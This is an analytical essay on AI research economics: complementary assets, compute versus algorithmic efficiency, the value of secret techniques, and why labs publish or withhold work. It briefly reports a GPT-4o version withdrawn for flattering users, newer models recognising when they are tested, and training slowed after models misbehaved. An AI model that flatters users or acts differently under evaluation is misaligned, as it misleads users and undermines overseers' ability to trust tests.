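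Some evidence comes from 2023, when someone posted the parameters of Meta's language model Llama online about a week after Meta began offering researchers access on request. Other groups released improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, start-ups and universities had based 30 per cent of their new language models on Llama or its close descendants. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept winning customers for their closed models. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that companies would find it hard to keep their models secret, but would not necessarily lose their market if a secret got out.

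Their prediction has been only partly right. A few companies lead in late 2026, but newcomers have been able to build models as well as applications. Anthropic did not exist when Google published the transformer, and in July 2026 two Chinese start-ups had models that ranked above Google's best.

Teece's distinction between generic and specialised assets helps to explain this. Training a model takes an enormous number of expensive chips, but they are largely generic, since a company can rent them and use them to train almost any model. A newcomer with rich investors can therefore get them, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's backing. Google's specialised assets, such as its search page and Android phones, are much harder to rent. User feedback may matter less than the economists suggested, since users' ratings helped to make one version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

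### How well does the argument fit the five cases?

| Technique | Who had the complementary assets | What Teece's argument predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Large companies with data and computers | The inventors earn little and large companies profit | Mostly this, with AT&T first and Google later |
| Transformer | Google | Google leads and profits | Google profited, but OpenAI led in chatbots and Google's models led only at times |
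| GANs | Nvidia and other large companies | Montreal earns little and a large company profits | Montreal earned little, but GAN products brought in little for anyone |
| Diffusion models | OpenAI, Google and Adobe | The universities earn little and large companies profit | Midjourney, a small company, profited early, and OpenAI led by 2026 |
| RLHF | DeepMind, through Google, and OpenAI, through Microsoft | Both profit | OpenAI did, DeepMind never released its chatbot, and Anthropic caught up |

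Teece's argument is most accurate in predicting who will not profit. The universities had no products or sales networks, and they earned little from backpropagation, GANs or diffusion models. Some of their researchers did very well because companies and investors would pay for their skills. Teece allows for this in his remarks on tacit knowledge, but he is mainly concerned with firms.

Teece's argument is less useful for predicting the winner. Midjourney had no chip factory, search engine or large sales force. It reached its customers through another company's chat service, so the assets it needed were generic. That explanation fits Teece's argument, but it is easy to give in hindsight.

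The transformer is the best test of the five because people could have listed the relevant assets in advance. In 2017 anyone would have named chips, data, engineers and users, and Google had all of them. Teece's prediction did worst in this case, but he was writing about profit, and Google's search business has kept growing. Google therefore looks less like an exception when judged by its financial results than by the rankings.

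### Was Google protecting its search business?

Teece's argument is about what a company is able to do, and it explains little about whether the company will want to do it. It therefore fits EMI, which had a product on sale but lacked the means to support it, better than it fits Google, which had the means but held its product back.

Economists have a standard explanation for why an established company might not launch a new product, which goes back to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. The company gains less than a newcomer would, because the product replaces some of its existing sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot would earn 30 a year but take 25 away from Google's search earnings, whoever offered it. If nobody else is about to launch one, Google gains only 5 by doing so, and a small risk to its reputation is enough to deter it. A start-up without a search business gains the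 full 30.

Once the start-up goes ahead, Google loses the 25 whatever it does. If it can win half the chatbot market, launching its own product brings in 15, three times its earlier gain. This fits Google's behavior, since it waited for years and then released Bard within months of ChatGPT.

But fear of embarrassment would also explain the timing. Once ChatGPT showed that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, Google had less to fear from releasing its own. Google's early use of BERT in search does not help separate the two explanations, because BERT did not threaten advertising or produce embarrassing text.

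Google declined to release its image generator, Imagen, in 2022, even though it posed little threat to search advertising. Anthropic, which had no older business to protect, also held back its assistant that year. Caution alone can therefore delay a release, and Google would probably have been slow even without its search revenue.

By Google's bad year in 2026, embarrassment was no longer much of a reason to hold back, because chatbots were commonplace and Google had released several. Yet one engineer blamed the company's neglect of coding partly on a wish to protect search traffic. Arrow's reasoning doesn't quite explain this either, because a coding tool takes few customers from a search engine. Google's search business may have held it back mainly by taking up its managers' attention.

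## How much of a lead comes from techniques and how much from computing power?

A laboratory can build a better model by using more compute or by using its compute more efficiently. If a new technique gives the same result with half the compute, adopting it is roughly as good as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency gain from better techniques and data, and call the result effective compute. If a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as a rival's, the rival needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match its effective compute.

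The evidence suggests that compute explains most of the improvement in the best models, while techniques matter more in small, cheap ones. At current rates of growth, being the only user of a technique that triples efficiency gives a developer a lead of about three and a half months.

### Google's techniques and OpenAI's training run

Cottier and colleagues found that developers had adopted Google's inventions most often. They checked which of 26 techniques each of ten large language models used, and gave a company one point each time a model used one of its techniques. Google's 14 techniques scored 55 points, OpenAI's five scored 19 and Meta's three scored 13.

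At least 41 of Google's 55 points came from models that other developers had built. Google itself built only one of the ten models, PaLM, which could have contributed at most 14 points. DeepMind, counted separately, built three.

The count gives the transformer no more weight than a small change to one of its internal functions. It also lists the transformer's general design, its encoder-decoder layout and its way of marking word order separately, though all three come from one 2017 paper. Cottier and colleagues urge particular caution about these numbers, and note that dropping one debatable entry would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

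GPT-4 had the largest known training run, but it is not among the ten models because OpenAI disclosed too little about how it was built. By the estimates available in 2023, training GPT-4 took nearly three times as much compute as training Google's PaLM 2. Anthropic, then about two years old, had used more than half as much compute for Claude 2 as Google had for PaLM 2. Google had done most of the largest training runs in the 2010s, so it had lost a lead in compute as well as having published techniques that others could use.

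These figures fit the idea that compute matters more than inventing the techniques, but they aren't enough to test it. Once every leading developer uses the transformer, a lead has to come from compute or from something a company keeps to itself.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these sources with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They estimated compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training text, and fitted the equation

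ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 per cent. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

The period term is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The company term shows whether a developer's models consistently score higher than their compute and release date would predict, which the study calls "secret sauce". The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model.

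A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds, so dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. Other things being equal, models in the last period (late 2024) had log-odds 0.69 higher than those in the first (early 2023). Since 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

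Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain why the best score rose from 30.2 per cent, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to explain why Nvidia's Minitron 4B needed less compute than Google's Flan UL2 to score at least 15 per cent.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models | Smallest models scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
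| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the best models, extra compute accounts for more than the whole rise in performance. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise the share at the frontier as 80 to 90 per cent. Compute explains why the best models score so much higher than basic ones, but not necessarily why one leading model beats another. Two companies with similar numbers of chips could still differ mainly in their techniques.

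Techniques made much more difference among small models. Minitron used about a fiftieth of Flan UL2's compute and scored slightly higher. Shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to this gain in efficiency. When the team included small developers in its analysis, the fall in compute was nearly 8,000-fold.

The company effects were large too, but they didn't favour the companies at the frontier. Nvidia and Microsoft were about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. By the same conversion, OpenAI was about ten times as efficient, but that estimate is so uncertain that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

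Some of the lead that the study attributes to secret techniques may come from compute it didn't count. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and distilling from it, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that other models had written. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that researchers usually count only the compute for training the small model and leave out the compute for the large one it learned from. This omission can make a small model look extremely efficient.

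Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If a company's lead came mainly from one reliable secret, its models would probably be more alike in efficiency. Some of the variation must reflect what each model was for, since a model specialised in programming may do poorly on a general test.

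The study also relies mainly on one test, although a check with difficult mathematics problems gave similar results. In that check, compute explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier, and shared progress brought an 11-fold gain. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Many of the 809 models are adaptations of the same underlying models, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

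Compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates, and they can differ widely. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch AI lists the later Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute would have added about 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be easily the largest contribution, so an eightfold error in the study's most important data point would not change its main conclusion.

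### Techniques that pay more at larger scale

Some techniques are worth more to a laboratory with more compute, so a single figure, such as a doubling of efficiency, can't describe their value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute small transformers and LSTMs, the main kind of recurrent network before 2017, needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which takes more training. Extending the trend gives a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023.

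The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Apart from a minimum error that no model can avoid, each network's error is roughly proportional to compute raised to a negative power, −p for the LSTM and −q for the transformer, where q is larger than p. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's advantage is

k × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute and k is a constant. If p were 0.07 and q were 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute would make the advantage 2.7 times as large.

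When a technique brings larger gains at larger scale, publishing it can help a richer rival more than the originator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small laboratory has 1 unit of compute and its rival has 10. The small laboratory discovers a technique that doubles efficiency at its own scale and quadruples it at the rival's. If it keeps the technique secret, its effective compute is 2 and the rival's is 10, so the gap narrows from tenfold to fivefold. If it publishes, its effective compute is still 2 but the rival's is 40, so the gap widens to twentyfold.

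A university that invents a technique typically has little compute to use it with. Google had plenty when it published the transformer. But once OpenAI was doing larger training runs than Google, the transformer was probably worth more per unit of compute to OpenAI than to Google.

The originator may not know how valuable a technique is when it publishes it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a version of the transformer's attention calculation that uses less memory, which Google's Noam Shazeer published in 2019. The benefit was not obvious at first because early tests used mostly small models, for which memory was not much of a problem. The technique became important as models grew, and developers used it in Google's PaLM and in outside models such as Falcon and StarCoder.

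Gundlach and colleagues removed the main changes that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 and found that the benefit of those changes hardly varied with scale. Most of them improved efficiency less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM and a modern transformer gave a 21.7-fold gain, while the measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9-fold.

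Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between the LSTM and the models of 2023. They attribute 88 per cent of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws. Chinchilla contributed a 3.7-fold gain, far less than the transformer.

The exact figures for large models are very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the LSTM experiments used. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large transformers, which may exaggerate the gap. Josephson estimates the transformer's advantage at large scale to be 10 to 50 times. The finding that this advantage grows with scale is more certain than any of these numbers.

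### Can techniques make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Many companies compete with far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Among countries, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

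In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered whether a company could overcome a tenfold gap in computing power by inventing better techniques, copying the leaders' techniques or distilling their models. Any of these reduces the leaders' advantage only if it helps companies with less computing power more than it helps the leaders. If a technique doubles everyone's efficiency, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

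A shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek had to find efficient methods, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI laboratories spend most of theirs on experiments. The leading companies can also pay more for researchers. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and sees no reason to expect poorer laboratories to invent faster.

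Copying helps the leaders too. Even a company that understood a new technique immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to do research.

Distillation more clearly favours companies with less compute, because the best models are the most useful to learn from. It can also preserve much of a model's usefulness. Voters in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation saves enough compute to close a tenfold gap. It concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though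 a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that.

There is good evidence that inventing a technique often takes little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. Developers could have produced about half of the techniques with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than twice as much as training the paper's largest model.

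But Barnett counted only experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new techniques has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory may be able to afford to invent a technique but not to exploit it, as the universities behind GANs and diffusion models found.

A more serious reply to Epoch AI is that a tenfold compute gap may amount to a lead of only a few months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability and estimates, from a weighted average of the results, that this minimum falls 60-fold each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match today's best models in just under seven months without buying more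 chips.

That rate may be too high, because such estimates depend on few models and can include distilled ones. Epoch AI's own best guess is a tenfold fall each year, which would make the wait one year. At either rate, the leaders would have advanced further by then. Epoch AI's claim that a poorer company won't catch up is therefore compatible with MIRI's claim that it needn't fall far behind.

### Turning a technique into months

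The same reasoning gives the value of a secret. Suppose two laboratories have equal compute and equally good methods, except that one also has a technique that multiplies its effective compute by g. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, the laboratory without the technique reaches the other's present level after t years, when G to the power t equals g. Taking logarithms gives

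t = ln(g) / ln(G)

If G is 10, a technique that triples efficiency gives a lead of about 6 months, and one that raises it 50-fold gives about 20 months. The same gain gives a shorter lead when everyone is improving faster.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year. Its best guess for progress in techniques and data is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Multiplying the two rates gives a G of about 50, with a range from 10 to 250 if the compute figure is right.

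| Gain from the technique (g) | Lead if G = 10 | Lead if G = 50 | Lead if G = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 month | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 3 | 5.7 months | 3.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 50 | 20.4 months | 12.0 months | 8.5 months |

Most secrets probably belong near the top of the table. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some mathematics and science tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in computing power would have. When G is 50, that is a lead of about seven months.

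The compute half of the estimate is firmer. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power every year. Together these imply that computing power is growing about four- to fivefold a year. That can't continue indefinitely, because the total computing power of new AI chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If training compute slowed to that rate, a technique equivalent to three times the compute would give a lead of about four months.

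Estimates of progress in techniques vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, puts improvements to the core training method since the transformer at less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, G would be about 6.5, which would extend the lead from a threefold technique to 7 months and the lead from a 50-fold technique to 25 months. But the estimate leaves out better data, which the essay also describes as important, so it is best treated as a lower limit.

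A G of 50 may also be too high for this purpose because measured progress depends on the starting point, as Gundlach and colleagues show. A series of ever larger modern models seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, simply because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same series doesn't improve in efficiency at all compared with ordinary transformers. A rival that lacks a new technique today still has the transformer, so G should measure progress against current methods. Some of Epoch AI's tenfold figure may come from comparisons with older methods, so real leads may be closer to those in the column for a G of 10.

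The formula also assumes that the rival never learns the technique. If the rival does learn it, the lead lasts only until the rival puts it to use, which can take less time than the formula gives. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 in four months, for instance, whereas the formula gives seven.

By the same formula, with G at 50, ten times as much compute gives a lead of about seven months, as does a technique that gives a tenfold gain. Open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months, so this estimate is at the upper end of that range, which seems plausible because open-weight developers can also distil. A lead based on compute should be harder to remove than one based on a technique, because a company can copy a technique from a paper but has to buy or rent chips.

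The efficiency gain g from a technique that depends on scale differs from one laboratory to another. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. In the example, the technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold for one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If G is 50, the technique would be worth nine days to a laboratory training at the smaller scale and more than four months to one training at the larger scale.

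## What is gained and lost by publishing a technique?

A laboratory that keeps a useful technique secret can expect a lead of a few months. For most of the 2010s the leading AI companies gave such leads away, mainly because publishing helped them hire and few of them had an AI product that a rival could threaten. They have disclosed much less about their methods since 2023. A company values its lead for the income it brings, but whether the public is better off depends on what the company does with that lead.

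### Why companies published

Recruiting was probably the strongest reason to publish. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed colleagues that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. He also wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science" once AI was more advanced. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during its dispute with Elon Musk.

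The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), explained why publishing helps companies recruit. Researchers prefer employers that let them publish because papers build a reputation they can take elsewhere, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers that allowed publication offered the same person roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish in late 2016, after critics had blamed its secrecy rules for its trouble in hiring them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing and that engineers were proud when others followed their work.

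Publishing also lets outsiders improve a technique, and the originator can then use their improvements. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a small Chinese company, devised a better way to represent word order in a transformer, and Google used it in PaLM the next year. Su's team could hardly have improved the transformer if Google had kept it secret. But Meta used the improvement too, in Llama, so Google gained a better model but no advantage over Meta.

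A company with complementary assets can also profit from a technique after publishing it. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that works out how to reach difficult ore. It earns more from its own deposits even if other mines copy the method, though less than if they had to pay for it. Nvidia was in this position with GANs because they ran on its chips.

It is harder to tell whether labs publish to get credit for being first. DeepMind published the full method of AlphaFold 2 on the same day that a rival group's paper on RoseTTAFold came out, but it had already promised a paper and had submitted it two months earlier. The shared date is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind published to avoid being beaten into print.

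None of these benefits is as direct as a licence fee. According to the Chinese news site 科学网, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, thinks drug companies can protect their published findings with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the transformer as the standard cautionary example, because nobody paid Google for it.

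### From GPT-2 to the embargo

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first famous case of a laboratory holding back a language model for fear of misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on the model's design and results but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own model of the same size, using the technique disclosed in OpenAI's paper and about $50,000 worth of free computing time.

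OpenAI withheld the technique too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report gave test scores and discussed safety at length, but left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. Google was also becoming less open. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers that February to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products.

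In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind staff, that the company held back generative AI papers it considered "strategic" for six months. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. The best open-weight models trailed the leaders by four to seven months in 2026, so a six-month embargo covers most of the time a new technique is likely to give a lead.

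DeepMind also blocked some papers entirely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. An outsider can't tell whether a paper was blocked because it would help a rival or because it would embarrass the company. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports the objection that such rules slow everyone down. DeepMind would presumably reply that it still publishes a great deal, and that its competitors stopped sharing their best methods first.

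Safety information also became scarcer. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. It had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

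By 2026 the leading American laboratories were publishing a good deal about safety and little about training. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. 科学网 reports that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. OpenAI still publishes safety work, and in the first week of December it explained how it measures alignment and disclosed that its newer models more often recognise when someone is testing them, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

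Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek published R1's method and weights together, and a revised version of its paper appeared in Nature in September 2025. Moonshot and Zhipu released open-weight models in 2026 that came close to the best American ones. A company that few foreign customers know or trust has good reason to let them download its model and run it themselves. But open weights don't reveal the training data, and Chinese companies keep some models closed. Alibaba gave away smaller Qwen models but offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as an online service.

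### How much has publishing fallen?

The available counts suggest that companies' share of conference papers has fallen, though these counts are only an indirect measure of secrecy. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then dropped noticeably, but was still higher at the end of the decade than at the start. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10 per cent of papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2022, and that industry funding declined after 2020.

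Both declines began before ChatGPT, so the race it set off can't fully explain them. The study of funding suggests that companies were moving to cheaper and quicker ways of announcing their work. A company's share can also fall simply because universities submit more papers. In addition, a minor paper counts the same as one like "Attention Is All You Need", and a company could withhold its ten most valuable ideas each year without visibly changing the total.

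Since 2018, the industry papers that still appear have documented more of the details needed to repeat an experiment than academic papers have. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because the remaining industry papers are essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, companies have become more selective about what they publish, and papers that would help a competitor are most likely to have disappeared.

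AI start-ups publish very few papers. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers led by staff at 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half had never produced one. The companies together accounted for one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025, according to an article in Science excerpted by Roughly Daily. The search left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of these companies announce their work.

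Another measure, a yearly index, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 index used new questions and included some companies for the first time. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The paper infers that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

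### Does openness make a race more dangerous?

Bostrom thought that greater openness about basic research would probably do some good in the near term, because more people could use the results. He worried about the period just before someone builds an AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader who stops to make its system safe may then lose its lead to a less careful developer. In his example, the safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. A safety measure that makes an AI much slower creates the same problem, because the leader needs a large enough advantage to stay ahead despite the slowdown.

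With the lags measured in 2026, a six-month stop would eliminate most or all of a leader's advantage over open-weight developers, and its advantage over other leading companies is usually even smaller. Even so, close competition evidently doesn't rule out a pause. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. FORSMILE adds that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable model in September. But the two companies were responding to similar incidents, and each loses less of its advantage by slowing down if the other does too.

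Openness may also spread power. Elon Musk defended OpenAI's original plan by arguing that no small group should have AI to itself. Bostrom accepts that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, and his analysis shows why it can help small laboratories. Suppose a breakthrough takes three discoveries, and a large laboratory is twice as likely as a small one to make each. If both have to make all three in secret, the large one is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to succeed. If the first two are public, it is only twice as likely.

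This holds when ideas are the main obstacle. When computing power is the obstacle, publication may help the richest companies most, because techniques like the transformer give larger gains at larger scale. Bostrom anticipated that open algorithms would make computing power more decisive, and that influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and power more closely.

His argument for secrecy also depends on the leader using its advantage to be cautious. It might instead use the time to build something more powerful. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, according to 科学网.

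### Attackers and defenders

Computer security researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This often favours defenders, because one company can write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 against assuming the same of AI research. Publication helps attackers more if they have the skill to use the idea and wouldn't have found it otherwise. It helps defenders more if a good remedy exists, they have the means to find it, and it spreads quickly.

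Many misuses of AI have only weak remedies. Along with the full GPT-2, OpenAI released a program that recognised about 95 per cent of the model's text. Websites could choose to run it, but it didn't help readers recognise the text themselves. Bostrom also points out that basic AI research rarely has a single application, so anyone deciding whether to publish a new training method can't list the attackers and defenders in advance.

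An easier case to judge came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. 凤凰网's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026) reports that the companies had told the American government and restricted access to the results. They warned the public but didn't publish the method. The remedy is to switch to newer encryption standards, which the companies said are unaffected, but switching is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. An attacker could use a published method long before most organisations had finished switching, so withholding it was sensible by Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

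It still had drawbacks. FORSMILE stresses that the companies didn't reveal which encryption was weak, so outsiders can't check their assurance that there is no immediate danger. Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell by almost 14 per cent at one point on 3 December, after days of rumours and official warnings but before the joint statement. Attackers also learned from the warning that there was something to find, and knowing that something is possible has helped rivals catch up before.

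Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of encryption five days before the joint statement. An AI model had produced those results too, so the company was evidently weighing each discovery separately.

### The case for open science

Scientists publish partly so that others can find their mistakes. Ioannidis began asking about companies with few papers after examining Theranos, the blood-testing start-up whose claims turned out to be fraudulent. He wonders how anyone can tell whether an AI company's results are true if it never documents them. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it has released enough code, data or parameters for others to check its results and build on them.

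Yann LeCun makes a broader political argument, quoted in a survey of the debate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He thinks proprietary AI systems will soon filter most of what people read, and that this is more dangerous than any imagined disaster caused by open ones. He led AI research at Meta, which was giving away its Llama models and did not sell access to them. His argument is also about finished models, which anyone can misuse without training anything. A paper on a new training method is less immediately useful to a criminal than a finished model, and more useful to a well-funded competitor, so it's possible to favour publishing methods and still oppose releasing the most powerful models.

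### Sharing only the safety methods

As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that developers could share their safety measures even if they kept quiet about whatever makes their systems more capable. Outsiders could then help with the safety work, and careless companies would have fewer excuses.

RLHF shows how hard it is to draw a line between techniques to publish and techniques to withhold. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it, but it also made OpenAI's models much more useful to customers. The 2017 paper would have been published under a rule to publish whatever makes models follow people's intentions, but held back under a rule to withhold whatever makes models more valuable, if anyone had recognized its value. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to judge that value from a simulated robot doing backflips and some mixed results on Atari games.

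Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, argued in 2023 that the work had probably been beneficial overall. He thought that developers would have arrived at something similar anyway, and that researchers needed a simple method like RLHF before they could study harder safety problems. The first point is plausible because many people had trained programs from human judgements before 2017. But he was judging his own work, and ChatGPT brought enormous investment into AI, which may have left less time to solve those harder problems.

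Research that looks safely academic can also improve models. To better understand what happens inside a model, Anthropic's researchers studied how transformers copy patterns from earlier in a text. In 2022 a Stanford-led group used tests based on that work to design H3, an alternative to the transformer.

Before publishing a method, a developer could ask whether a competitor with no interest in safety would adopt it. For RLHF, the answer would have been yes, at least by 2022. But this test would also discourage publishing the safety methods that the public most wants to see spread, since competitors adopt a method most readily when it improves their products.

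### Secrecy and outside oversight

Competitors can learn something useful even from a measurement. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

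METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning, and important parts of the argument are missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but recommends that Congress demand the full version.

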